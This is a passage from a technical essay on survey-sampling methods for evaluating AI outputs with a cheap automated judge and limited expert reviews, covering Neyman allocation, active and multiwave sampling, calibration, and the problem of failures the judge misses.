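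*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) developed this approach for machine learning. With a uniform sampling rate, its estimator is the ordinary PPI estimator. Zrnic and Candès make the rate proportional to a measure of the model's uncertainty. For a numerical outcome, they train a second model on older labelled data to predict the size of the first model's errors. For a yes-or-no outcome, they use twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of a yes.

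This yes-or-no rule changes the rates too sharply. If the probabilities are accurate and the prediction is the more likely verdict, the expected squared error on an output is its chance of being wrong. Making πᵢ proportional to that chance gives every output the same expected value of (Yᵢ − mᵢ)²/πᵢ, and the total variance is the same as under a uniform rate. In the running example, the rule would send about 339 flagged and 161 unflagged outputs to experts, for a standard error of 0.75 points, which is also the difference estimator's standard error in a random sample. Making πᵢ proportional to the square root of the chance of error lowers the standard error to 0.54 points. Models' probabilities are rarely accurate, so real results can be better or worse than this.

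Zrnic and Candès applied active inference to public opinion surveys, census data and protein research, and reported that it can save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need. Classical methods don't use the model's predictions, so part of the saving comes from the predictions rather than the choice of what to label.

Angelopoulos and colleagues, whose cost formula for a uniform review rate appeared earlier, also derived the best rates when they vary by output. They again use the square root of the expected squared error, but unlike Zrnic and Candès, they deal with inclusion probabilities that would exceed 1. They send every output whose expected error is above a threshold to an expert and sample the others in proportion to their expected error. They use a computer search to find the threshold that gives the lowest variance for a given budget. An evaluator with a fixed number of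 reviews can more simply set any probability above 1 to 1 and share the leftover reviews among the other outputs, repeating this if it pushes more of them above 1.

### Judges that are confidently wrong

These rules rely on the judge's confidence, and a judge can be confident about outputs it often gets wrong. Suppose the judge in the running example estimates a 0.01% chance of failure for unflagged outputs, when the true chance is 1%. Neyman allocation based on that estimate would send 360 reviews to flagged outputs and 140 to unflagged ones. The standard error would be 0.80 points, higher than the 0.64 points from proportional allocation.

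The estimate would still be unbiased, because the evaluator knows the actual inclusion probabilities and weights the verdicts accordingly. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which introduces the software library GLIDE, makes the same point about the library's ready-made samplers. GLIDE also offers Neyman allocation based on how much the judge's scores vary within each stratum. This is unsuitable for strata defined by a yes-or-no flag, because all the scores in a stratum are then identical.

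A simple precaution is to average the judge's allocation with a proportional one. In the example, this sends about 192 flagged and 308 unflagged outputs to experts, and the standard error falls to 0.55 points, close to the best possible. Every output also keeps at least half the chance of review it would have under uniform sampling, so the variance can't be much more than twice what uniform sampling would give with the same predictions.

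*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) sets the mixture of active and uniform sampling by estimating how well the uncertainty scores reflect the model's errors, with better scores moving the rates closer to active sampling. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) also addresses the problem that noisy uncertainty scores can make active inference unreliable. It looks for the smooth relationship between score and labelling rate that gives the lowest variance, rather than sampling in direct proportion to the scores.

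### What unequal rates have saved in practice

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rule on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between answers by GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a root mean squared error of 0.05, they needed about 40% of the budget of an expert-only study. But a language model stood in for the expert, with each vote decided by the majority of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The judge was a smaller model trained on other comparisons to predict Gemini's votes, and it may have predicted them better than it would have predicted a doctor's. They also took the settings for the sampling rule from those other comparisons. The required precision was modest, since 100 expert votes would achieve it without a judge.

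Much of that saving came from using the judge at all. On AttributedQA, where people gave the verdicts, varying the rate by expected error did only slightly better than the best uniform rate. The estimated uncertainty varied little between answers there. A rule that used the judge's true errors often did much better, so better estimates of a judge's uncertainty could make active sampling more useful.

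Kim calculated that reviewing two strata at unequal rates reduces the number of expert reviews by at most 12.9%. The calculation was motivated by uneven agreement between experts and language models on empathic communication, but it used assumed values of R². The reduction is 12.9% when R² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. In another of Kim's examples, two strata of 500 outputs have R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the evaluator wants the precision of 200 expert reviews. The best design uses 33 reviews in the first stratum and 61 in the second, 94 in total, whereas a uniform rate would need about 101.

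These savings are much smaller than the 34% in the running example because Kim assumed that expert verdicts vary equally in both strata. Under that assumption, the typical error is only about twice as large in one stratum as in the other, even with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1. In the running example it is five times as large, mainly because the verdicts on unflagged outputs hardly vary.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports results between these figures. It divides test questions into five strata by semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. Proportional allocation had 91% of the mean squared error of uniform sampling. Approximate Neyman allocation had 84%, about the same as Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations.

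The most thorough comparison is in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026). It used three datasets of human preferences between answers, and AttributedQA ratings of 19 systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions. The baseline method was to sort the outputs into ten strata by judge score, sample each stratum in proportion to its size and take the weighted average of the human verdicts. In the main tests, adding the best fixed residual correction within each stratum reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Sampling strata out of proportion to their size sometimes reduced the error more, but increased it when the judge was confident about outputs on which people's verdicts varied.

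The choice of comparison also made a large difference in their results. On AttributedQA, their adaptation of Li, Zrnic and Candès's method did better than uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but better than the simple stratified average for only four. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu (2026) compared a more adaptive method with uniform sampling on eight datasets and found that the extra adaptivity sometimes made estimates less precise. Liu and colleagues add that a lower error for each system did not always make it easier to pick the best system.

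Unequal sampling rates help little when failures and successes are both common. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no verdict is 0.50 at a failure rate of 50% and 0.40 at 20%, so strata with these failure rates need almost the same sampling rate. At a failure rate of 1%, the standard deviation drops to 0.10. Unequal sampling rates therefore help most when failures are rare and the judge can tell which outputs are almost certainly fine, but overconfidence also does the most harm in that situation. For preference ratings, Liu and colleagues' simple method is a sensible default. For rare failures, Neyman allocation is worth trying, with cautious guesses about the unflagged outputs.

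### What predicts failure

An evaluator may instead want to know what makes failure more likely, as in the earlier example of the coding agent and its ambiguous instructions. The quantity to estimate is then a regression coefficient. In large samples, the error in a coefficient behaves like the error in an average of influence functions, so Neyman allocation works for coefficients too:

nₕ proportional to Nₕ × (standard deviation of the influence function in stratum h)

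For a failure rate, an output's influence is its verdict minus the average verdict, and this becomes the original rule.

*Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (Lumley and Chen, 2022) uses the formula to explain why case-control studies often have equal numbers of cases and controls. In a logistic regression, a unit's influence is proportional to x(y − p), where x is the characteristic, y is 1 for a case and 0 for a control, and p is the predicted risk. If the outcome is rare, this is close to x for a case and −px for a control. Influence therefore varies about p times as much among controls as among cases, but there are about 1/p times as many controls. The two effects cancel, so each group should get the same number of measurements.

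Equal numbers of failed and successful tasks are best if the characteristic has little effect. The coding example was close to this, with 400 failed tasks and about 480 successful ones. But 40% of the failed tasks and 10% of the successful ones had ambiguous instructions, so the best split for estimating the log odds ratio would be about 38% failed tasks and 62% successful ones.

*Optimal Sampling for Design-Based Estimators of Regression Models* (Chen and Lumley, 2021) applies the rule to the Wilms tumour data. It compares ways of choosing about 1,340 of the 3,915 children for a central reading, to estimate how strongly unfavourable histology predicts relapse.

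| | Children | Proportional | All relapses, equal controls | Best for weighting | Best for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relapse, local reading favourable | 3,026 | 1,034 | 507 | 736 | 747 |
| No relapse, local reading unfavourable | 220 | 75 | 162 | 144 | 142 |
| Relapse, local reading favourable | 507 | 173 | 507 | 345 | 351 |
| Relapse, local reading unfavourable | 162 | 55 | 162 | 113 | 98 |
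| Standard error with calibrated weights | | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.081 | 0.079 |

The best designs leave about a third of the relapsed children without a central reading. They use those readings instead for children who did not relapse and whose tumours looked favourable, who correspond to AI outputs that look fine. Chen and Lumley calculated the influence functions for the "best for weighting" design from the full data, which a real study would not have, so the design's standard error is more a goal to aim for than a prediction of what a real study would achieve.

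### Why calibration changes the best design

After calibration on predicted influences, only the part of each unit's influence that the predictions miss adds to the variance. Chen and Lumley therefore replace the standard deviation of the influence function with that of this residual. A stratum whose influences vary widely needs few expensive measurements if phase-one data predict those influences well.

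Designing the sample for calibration usually makes little practical difference for a single coefficient. In one simulation of a study that measured 600 of 4,000 people, the predicted influences had a correlation of 0.9 with the true ones. With a simple random sample, calibration reduced the mean squared error from 1.67 to 0.55 thousandths. Using the best design for calibration reduced it only slightly further, to 0.50. The best design for weighting gave 0.57, no better than simple random sampling with calibration.

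Chen and Lumley explain why the gains are small. If the predictions are good, calibration removes most of the variance, so a better design can add little. If they are poor, the residuals are almost the same as the influences, so the two designs are almost the same. Between these cases there is some room for improvement, but the evaluator can't estimate the residuals before collecting any expensive measurements. The two designs were also very similar for yes-or-no outcomes. It is therefore reasonable to design a one-question study as if the analysis will use simple weighting, and then calibrate the weights in the analysis.

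Lumley and Chen note that designs for analyses that rely entirely on a statistical model often select only units with extreme values. This can be very efficient if the model is right. But the other units have no chance of selection, so the evaluator can't fall back on weighting if the model is wrong.

### Several questions at once

A single set of reviews often has to answer several questions, and the best allocation for one may be poor for another. Yang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the variances, a criterion that statisticians call A-optimality. If question q has priority a_q and standard deviation S_qh in stratum h, the solution is

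nₕ proportional to Nₕ × √(Σ a_q S_qh²)

where the sum runs over the questions. This is Neyman allocation with a combined standard deviation.

Suppose one judge flags 500 of 10,000 outputs for unsafe advice and another flags 200 different outputs for invented citations. Unsafe advice appears in 60% of the outputs flagged for it and 1% of the other 9,500. Invented citations appear in 70% of the outputs flagged for them and 0.5% of the other 9,800. Experts check 500 outputs for both problems.

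| Design | Flagged for advice | Flagged for citations | No flag | Standard error, unsafe advice | Standard error, invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for unsafe advice | 103 | 8 | 389 | 0.51 points | 0.46 points |
| Best for invented citations | 23 | 58 | 419 | 0.67 points | 0.34 points |
| Equal priority | 84 | 32 | 384 | 0.52 points | 0.36 points |

The joint design is almost as good for each question as the design made for that question alone. It works well here because answering either question requires sending most reviews to unflagged outputs.

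Yang and colleagues simulated ten studies with two or four coefficients of interest, each with 1,000 expensive measurements on a cohort of 10,000. The joint design always had a lower total variance than case-control sampling, by about 2% to 20%. A simpler method, which divides the measurements equally between the questions and applies Neyman allocation to each share, was usually almost as good as the joint design. Compared with equal priorities, giving one question three times the priority of the other reduced precision on the less important question only a little, while giving that question no priority reduced it much more. If the questions use different units, the evaluator should put them on a common scale, or the question with the largest numbers will dominate the design.

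Planning for calibration can matter much more when there are several questions than when there is only one. Yang and colleagues show this with the records of 1,595 people with HIV at a clinic in Tennessee. Staff had checked every electronic record against the patient's full chart, so the researchers could test what would have happened if staff had checked only 200. They studied how a patient's count of CD4 immune cells predicted two outcomes, death and AIDS-defining illness. The electronic records were always right about who had died, but only 35% of the AIDS-defining illnesses in them were real.

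Calibration reduced the variance of the death coefficient by 92% to 97%, but the variance of the illness coefficient by only 6% to 22%. The design for simple weighting wasted chart reviews on the death coefficient, which could already be estimated from the cheap records. The design for calibration concentrated reviews on illness, and its total variance was 28% lower. An evaluator would face a similar situation with a judge that almost always agrees with experts about privacy leaks but is unreliable on medical advice. Most of the expert reviews should then go where they improve the estimate for medical advice.

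## Choosing reviews in several waves

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation of the verdicts in each stratum, which nobody knows until experts have read some outputs. A rough guess is often good enough, but in the running example a judge that was confidently wrong about unflagged outputs raised the standard error from 0.51 to 0.80 percentage points. In 2015, in work on biomarkers for arthritis, McIsaac and Cook proposed taking a first wave of expensive measurements at preset rates, using the results to estimate where more measurements would help most, and choosing the next wave accordingly. Chen and Lumley (2020), in *Optimal Multi-Wave Sampling for Regression Modelling in Two-Phase Designs*, note that this saves the cost of a separate pilot study, because the first-wave measurements also count towards the final estimate.

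Suppose the evaluator uses 200 of the 500 reviews for a first wave of 50 flagged and 150 unflagged outputs. The experts find 30 failures among the flagged outputs and 2 among the unflagged ones. With failure rates of 60% and 1.3%, Neyman allocation assigns about 92 of the 500 reviews to flagged outputs and 408 to unflagged ones, so the second wave has 42 flagged and 258 unflagged outputs. That split has a standard error of 0.51 points, the same as the best possible split.

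About 22% of the time, however, the first wave contains no unflagged failures. The estimated standard deviation among unflagged outputs is then zero, so the rule assigns all 300 remaining reviews to flagged outputs. The evaluator would report a failure rate that is too low, about 3.0%, with a standard error that is far too small, 0.07 points.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by using a little prior knowledge. For example, they could plan the second wave as if experts had already read another 100 unflagged outputs and found one failure. If the first wave had no unflagged failures, the assumed failure rate among unflagged outputs would then be 1 in 250, and the second wave would have 95 flagged and 205 unflagged outputs. This split gives a standard error of 0.52 points. The evaluator uses the 100 imaginary outputs only to choose what to review and leaves them out of the estimate.

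### Planning the first wave with prior information

Chen and Lumley use prior information in a similar way for regression coefficients. They start with rough beliefs about how well the cheap measurement predicts the expensive one and how strongly the expensive one predicts the outcome. They combine these beliefs with the phase-one data to predict the expensive measurement for everyone, then estimate each person's influence on the coefficient and apply Neyman allocation to the first wave. They then update the predictions with the first-wave results and plan the second wave.

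They tested this on 1,000 simulated cohorts of 1,000 people, 15% of whom had an exposure that was expensive to measure. A cheap test for the exposure had a sensitivity and specificity of 80% or 90%. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated log odds ratio when the true value was 1 and the test was 80% accurate. A balanced wave takes equal numbers from each stratum.

| Design | 1/6 of measurements in first wave | 1/2 in first wave | 5/6 in first wave |
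|---|---|---|---|
| First wave planned with priors | 0.078–0.083 | 0.074–0.085 | 0.078–0.084 |
| Balanced first wave | 0.165 | 0.091 | 0.089 |
| Proportional first wave | 0.248 | 0.102 | 0.104 |

For comparison, a single balanced wave had an error of 0.090, a single proportional wave 0.104, and the best design, calculated from the full data, 0.078.

Without priors, a small first wave hurt accuracy because it gave poor estimates of where to sample next. In two of the six settings, putting a sixth of the measurements in a proportional first wave made the error eight or nine times as large as with a single proportional wave. A larger first wave was safer but brought little benefit. With half the measurements in a balanced first wave, the error was between 8% lower and 1% higher than with a single balanced wave.

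Designs that used priors stayed within 18% of the best design's error in every setting. In the Wilms tumour data, Chen and Lumley chose 720 of 3,915 children for central readings. The error was 0.015 to 0.018 with priors, compared with 0.016 for the best design, 0.025 to 0.029 for two waves with a balanced start, and 0.026 for a single balanced wave.

These priors were fairly accurate, though. Even the worst were centred only 0.5 below the true values on the log-odds scale, which misstates the odds by a factor of about 1.6. By comparison, the overconfident judge in the running example was wrong about unflagged outputs by a factor of 100. Chen and Lumley report that vague priors did better than confident ones when the priors were badly centred, and they recommend weak priors.

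### Why ordinary weights can fail

After two waves, the obvious design weight is one divided by an output's total chance of review. If experts read 408 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs, each of those 408 would have a weight of 23.3. If the second wave skipped unflagged outputs, each of the 150 reviewed in the first wave would have a weight of 63.3.

These weights give a biased estimate. Suppose the evaluator sends 42 flagged and 258 unflagged outputs to the second wave if the first wave found any unflagged failure, and 300 flagged outputs otherwise. Over repeated draws, the estimated failure rate averages about 3.82% instead of 3.95%. When the first wave happens to find no unflagged failures, the evaluator reviews no more unflagged outputs, so the low estimate is not corrected. When it happens to find too many, the extra reviews bring the estimate back down towards the true rate.

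The earlier proof that weighting removes bias assumed fixed inclusion probabilities, but here the second-wave probabilities depend on first-wave verdicts. The reviews are also no longer independent, because a verdict on one output can change another output's chance of review. As a result, the usual central limit theorem, on which most confidence intervals rely, no longer applies directly. According to Kluger and Bates, earlier multiwave studies ignored this dependence when deriving their designs and then checked in simulations that the intervals worked.

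### A separate weight for each wave

Kluger and Bates solve the problem by weighting each wave separately. In each wave, every output not yet reviewed enters by an independent coin flip, with a probability that can depend on its phase-one data and on all earlier verdicts. Write πᵢ₁ and πᵢ₂ for output i's probabilities in the two waves, and let Rᵢ₁ and Rᵢ₂ be 1 if the output is selected in that wave and 0 if not. The wave-specific weights are

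Wᵢ₁ = Rᵢ₁/πᵢ₁

Wᵢ₂ = (1 − Rᵢ₁)/(1 − πᵢ₁) × Rᵢ₂/πᵢ₂

The extra factor in Wᵢ₂ corrects for drawing the second wave only from outputs that were not selected in the first. With more waves, the weight gains another such factor for each earlier wave in which the output was not selected.

The combined weight is

Wᵢ = c₁Wᵢ₁ + c₂Wᵢ₂

where c₁ and c₂ add up to 1. The evaluator must fix them in advance, and Kluger and Bates suggest making them proportional to the expected sizes of the waves. With 200 reviews in the first wave and 300 in the second, c₁ is 0.4 and c₂ is 0.6.

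Take a flagged output that experts first read in the second wave. Its first-wave probability was 50/500 = 0.1. The second wave aimed to read 42 of the remaining 450 flagged outputs, so its probability there was 42/450 = 0.0933. Its weight is

0.6 × 1/(1 − 0.1) × 1/0.0933 = 7.1

If experts had read the flagged output in the first wave instead, its weight would be 0.4/0.1 = 4. The chance that they read it in the second wave is 0.9 × 0.0933 = 0.084, and the chance that they read it in the first is 0.1, so its weight averages 0.084 × 7.1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. The corresponding weights for unflagged outputs are 22.1 and 25.3.

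The average stays at 1 even though the second-wave probabilities depend on earlier verdicts. Once the first wave is over, πᵢ₂ is a known number, and Rᵢ₂/πᵢ₂ averages 1 over the second set of coin flips. That leaves (1 − Rᵢ₁)/(1 − πᵢ₁), which averages 1 over the first set. Kluger and Bates also prove that the weighted values of any two outputs are uncorrelated, though not independent.

Using separate weights reduces precision only slightly here. The standard error is about 0.52 points if the evaluator also uses each group's failure rate as a prediction, compared with 0.51 if the same second-wave probabilities are fixed in advance and the evaluator uses ordinary weights.

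### The estimator and its guarantees

Kluger and Bates use these weights in their Multiwave Predict-Then-Debias estimator. For estimating a failure rate, this is the tuned difference estimator with multiwave weights on the reviewed outputs.

For other quantities, the evaluator runs the same analysis three times. For example, a regression is fitted to the expert verdicts on reviewed outputs, to the judge scores on the same outputs, and to the judge scores on all outputs. The first two fits use the multiwave weights. The final estimate is the expert-based coefficient plus a tuned multiple of the gap between the two judge-based coefficients.

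The method requires every probability in every wave to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Ordinary weighting already rules out 0. This method also rules out 1, because an output certain to enter the first wave could never reach the second, and the weight formula would divide by zero. In their simulations, Kluger and Bates capped the probabilities at 0.95 and set a floor of a quarter of the uniform rate.

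This lower limit prevents the worst outcome in the running example. If the first wave found no failures among the unflagged outputs, the second would still include about 72 unflagged outputs, each with a weight of about 80. There is about an even chance that at least one of them is a failure. A single failure would add 0.8 points to the estimate, so the result would be noisy, and a weak prior would still help.

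Kluger and Bates prove that, as the sample grows, the estimator converges to the true value and its error becomes approximately normally distributed. Under some further smoothness conditions, its confidence intervals also have the right coverage in large samples. The proof of normality assumes that the phase-one outputs are a random sample from the population of interest, that the number of waves is fixed, and that the sampling rule in each wave converges, however slowly, as the number of outputs grows.

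The normality result covers percentiles as well as averages and regression coefficients, though percentiles need a different standard error formula. Kluger and Bates searched 101 papers and found none that had proved such a result for multiwave sampling before theirs.

The proof doesn't cover retraining the judge between waves or drawing an exact number of outputs from each stratum in each wave. Many epidemiologists draw exact numbers, and Kluger and Bates expect this to be more precise than coin flips.

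### How much the extra waves gained

Kluger and Bates tested the method on one synthetic and three real datasets, estimating four regression coefficients and a percentile. Each simulation started with 10,000 or 20,000 units and took 1,000 to 5,000 expensive measurements. A random first wave used a quarter or a third of these measurements, and the later waves split the rest equally. Before each later wave, they used the earlier measurements to estimate which units had the largest prediction errors, and sampled those units at higher rates.

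They compared this with a single random sample analysed with the same type of estimator, so any gain came from choosing what to measure. The best adaptive designs performed as well as random samples up to about 1.8 times as large. In most cases, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. Using six waves instead of two helped modestly in some experiments, but using 26 brought no discernible further gain. Yang and colleagues similarly report that two to six waves have been useful in practice.

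In another test, Kluger and Bates used photographs of fields in Zimbabwe and 500 yield measurements to estimate the 95th percentile of maize yields. Estimates from the photographs alone could be far too low. Adaptive sampling was notably more precise than random sampling, and it did slightly better when later waves could choose fields that earlier waves had skipped.

Two other designs avoided the dependence between waves. One used 250 of its 1,000 measurements as a pilot to set the sampling rates, then discarded them. The other set the rates for the eastern United States using data from the western half of the country. Both were usually less precise than sampling in six waves. In two of three experiments, the rates based on western data did worse than uniform sampling. Evaluators who use verdicts on an old model to plan reviews of a new one could have the same problem.

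Ordinary weights based on the total chance of review did well in these tests. They gave the most precise estimates when combined with weight calibration, but in one experiment their confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. Calibration with the multiwave weights was somewhat less precise, but its intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

### Updating the plan after every review

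*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) goes further and updates the plan after every human label. Its problem is slightly different, because it divides labels among many questions, each with its own estimate, instead of choosing individual outputs. As in the argument behind Neyman allocation, the next label goes where it reduces the variance most, after allowing for the question's importance and the label's cost. For a question with n_q labels and residual variance A_q, the reduction is about A_q/n_q². If two questions have ten labels each and residual variances of 4 and 1, the reductions are about 0.04 and 0.01, so the next label goes to the first question if importance and cost are equal.

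Since A_q is unknown, the method uses an upper confidence limit for it. A question with few labels has a high limit and so gets more labels. Without the limit, a question whose first few labels happened to agree could look easy and never get another. In tests, a version without it had a total variance 128% above the best possible.

Ye and colleagues prove that the excess variance over the best allocation shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the budget, while the variance itself shrinks only as the inverse of the budget. With 100 synthetic questions and 2,000 labels, the excess was 3.2%, compared with 34.4% when every question got the same number of labels. They also used 68 real survey questions, with GPT-4o predicting each person's answers from a profile. The predictions were useless for 38% of the questions. The table gives the excess variance for three methods.

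| Total labels | Updated after every label | Pilot, then fixed plan | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5% | 21.1% | 11.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 19.7% | 10.6% |
| 2,000 | 2.1% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

The pilot did badly because it gave only about six labels per question at a budget of 1,000, too few to estimate the residual variances.

These percentages measure how well each method allocated the labels. Ye and colleagues calculated them from the true residual variances and did not measure the errors of the estimates or the coverage of confidence intervals. Their theorem also covers only allocation. An evaluator who stops labelling a question because its early labels agreed faces the same kind of bias as in the two-wave example, and would need a separate argument that the intervals are valid.

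The rule can also divide reviews between strata to estimate a single failure rate, if the evaluator sets each stratum's importance to the square of its share of the outputs. But Ye and colleagues advise having at least about ten units to choose between, with an average of ten labels each, and the running example has only two strata. They also allow updates after each batch of labels instead of after each label, which means working in waves.

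### When one wave is enough

Using several waves adds little when the evaluator can already guess the failure rates reasonably well. In the running example, a single wave based on rough guesses gave a standard error within 0.01 points of the best possible, so later waves could barely improve it. A first wave mainly protects against a badly wrong guess.

With a small budget, reviewing in waves may not provide this protection. If experts can read only 60 outputs and the first wave includes 15 unflagged ones, that wave has about a 14% chance of containing an unflagged failure. The evaluator would learn almost nothing about the stratum that matters most, and Chen and Lumley's results show that adapting to such poor information can be worse than not adapting.

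Adapting the allocation between waves does not help if the judge's errors are spread evenly. When Ye and colleagues made all 68 questions equally difficult, equal allocation was already optimal, and their adaptive method's variance was 1.9% higher because it used labels to look for differences that did not exist.

Several waves are sometimes impractical. A hospital may be able to spare its doctors for only one afternoon, or a release decision may be due before a second wave could finish. The evaluator should then use a single wave and allocate reviews based on cautious guesses, perhaps averaging that allocation with a proportional one as a safeguard.

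If waves are practical, two or three are a reasonable start. They also let the evaluator redraw the strata. Yang and colleagues note that strata are best when Neyman allocation gives each the same number of reviews. In the running example, the allocation is 103 reviews for flagged outputs and 397 for unflagged ones, so the evaluator should look for a way to split the unflagged group.

### What to record

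Multiwave weights depend on selection probabilities that the evaluator may be unable to reconstruct later. For every output in every wave, Kluger and Bates store the selection probability, the random number that decided selection, and whether the output was selected, along with the phase-one data and any expert verdict.

The record has to include the outputs that each wave did not select. An output that experts first read in the third wave needs its probabilities from all three waves, and a log of only the selected outputs would lack the first two. The evaluator should also save the probabilities before each draw. Rerunning the sampling rule at the end of the study would use verdicts that did not exist at the time of the draw, and would give different probabilities.

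Before the first wave, the evaluator should write down the shares c₁, c₂ and so on, along with the procedure for turning verdicts into new selection probabilities. Keeping each wave's code, random seed and a copy of the data the rule used helps someone else repeat the draw. The log should also mark any review an expert requested outside the plan, since its selection probability is unknown.

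## Failures that the cheap judge misses

The failures that a judge misses are the hardest part of a failure rate to estimate. In the running example, a sample of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged outputs contains on average only 2.5 of the 95 missed failures, each with a weight of 38. The table shows how the results depend on that number, assuming that experts find the expected 150 failures among the flagged outputs.

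| Unflagged failures found | Chance | Estimated failure rate | Estimated standard error | Judge's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 3.00% | 0.11 points | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 3.38% | 0.39 points | 89% |
| 2 | 26% | 3.76% | 0.54 points | 80% |
| 3 | 22% | 4.14% | 0.66 points | 72% |
| 5 | 7% | 4.90% | 0.84 points | 61% |

The top row is dangerous because the estimate is wrong but looks precise. The estimate is 300 failures instead of 395, and the standard error is so small that the usual 95% interval, 2.8% to 3.2%, excludes the true rate.

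Neyman allocation, which assigns 397 reviews to unflagged outputs, lowers the chance of finding none of the failures the judge missed to just under 2%. But that chance rises as the judge improves. If the judge had missed only 19 failures, experts reviewing 250 unflagged outputs would find none of them about 60% of the time.

The judge may have missed many failures even if a random sample of unflagged outputs contains none. If a fraction p of the unflagged outputs fail, the chance that n random reviews find no failure is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. With 250 reviews, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%, so the judge could still have missed about 114 failures. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 4.1%, even ignoring sampling error among the flagged outputs.

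*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this problem the "empty-tail artifact" and gives an example from its own experiments. The researchers set a software tool to fail at random in 0.1%, 0.05% or 0.01% of trials. The tool never failed in any of 90 batches, each with at most 50 trials. Even at 0.1%, a batch of 50 has a 95% chance of having no failures. The empty results looked just like the sharp change in model behaviour that the researchers had predicted, but they came from the sample size.

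Checking fewer unflagged outputs can also make the cheap judge look better. Search engineers estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that a system retrieves, by checking a sample of the documents it left out. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that engineers who evaluate their own system have an incentive to keep that sample small, since a small sample is less likely to contain a relevant document. In the running example, cutting the unflagged reviews from 250 to 60 would raise the chance of finding no missed failures, and so estimating perfect sensitivity, from 8% to about 55%.

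### A simulation with few false negatives

Cronin and Vickers tested how well corrections for verification bias work when a study finds few false negatives, people with the disease who score low on the test. They simulated 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, and gave everyone a test score. They measured the test's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. The true AUC was 0.75, and guessing would give 0.5.

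They then hid most people's disease status. About 10% of people had the definitive check, from 0.6% of those in the lowest tenth of scores to 34% in the highest. Selection depended only on the score, as the correction requires. In five draws from the same 5,000 people, they found between zero and four of the 99 cases with scores below the median. The corrected AUCs ranged from 0.550 to 0.852, so the same test could look almost useless or very good.

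The table summarises 2,000 simulations of each design. The last column shows how often bootstrap intervals contained the true value.

| Share checked overall | Lowest tenth of scores | Highest tenth of scores | Middle 95% of AUC estimates | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 94.5% | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 30% | 3% | 74% | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 34% | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
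| 10% | 6.4% | 14.4% | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

The corrected estimates averaged close to 0.75, except in the last design, where they averaged 0.728. The main problem was how much they varied. In the last two rows, about 500 checks spread fairly evenly gave much better estimates than about 3,000 that almost never included people with low scores, so who gets checked can matter more than how many people are checked.

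Published studies had the same weakness. One study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 122 definitive examinations among 435 women. It found no false negatives, and Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single one would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%. But a heart disease study with 32 false negatives was fairly robust. With 25 or 40 instead, its corrected sensitivity of 65% would have changed by only three points.

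They advise giving at least a confidence interval with every corrected figure. But they warn that when false negatives are few, both the standard formulas and the bootstrap give intervals that are too narrow, the bootstrap because resampling a study with no false negatives never produces one. They doubt that any correction can work when a study finds no false negatives. Like Day and colleagues, they suggest checking a random sample of people with negative results, but add that it must be large enough to include an adequate number of cases. In medicine, this exposes healthy people to unnecessary procedures, whereas reading an extra AI output takes only an expert's time.

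### Minimum review rates and second judges

A minimum review rate for every stratum limits how much any one failure can count. In the earlier example, the judge's score separates 1,000 borderline outputs from 8,500 apparently safe ones, 35 of which fail. Under Neyman allocation, experts review 265 of the apparently safe outputs, and there is a 33% chance that none of those is a failure. Requiring review of at least 4% of every stratum would raise the 265 to 340 and cap the weights at 25. The chance of finding no failures in this group would drop to 24%, while the standard error would rise only from 0.44 to 0.46 points.

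This precaution takes little effort, but it is weak. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in the safe group, experts would have to read about 700 of its outputs, which is more than the whole budget allows.

A second judge can help by finding where the first judge's misses are concentrated. Suppose the second judge flags 400 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs, including 60 of the 95 missed failures. With the best allocation, 500 reviews then give a standard error of 0.40 points, instead of 0.51 with one judge. Reaching 0.40 with one judge would take about 780 reviews. At $0.05 per score, the second judge costs $475, about the same as 48 expert reviews at $10 each.

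The benefit depends on the two judges making different mistakes. If the second judge is the same model with a slightly different prompt, its 400 flags might include only about four missed failures, no more than 400 outputs chosen at random would. Even with a good second judge, experts would have about a 31% chance of finding no failure among the outputs that both judges passed.

Adding strata helps only up to a point, because each stratum then gets fewer reviews. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied this with 1.7 million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. A simple keyword filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Of the comments it let through, 4.1% were toxic. Wei and colleagues sorted those comments into strata using a language model's scores, and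 used a pilot sample from each stratum to decide where more labels would help. They added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary acceptable one to each pilot so that no stratum would appear to have no toxic comments.

The best designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value. When toxic comments were rarer, using more strata didn't help, because the pilots were too small to show how the strata differed.

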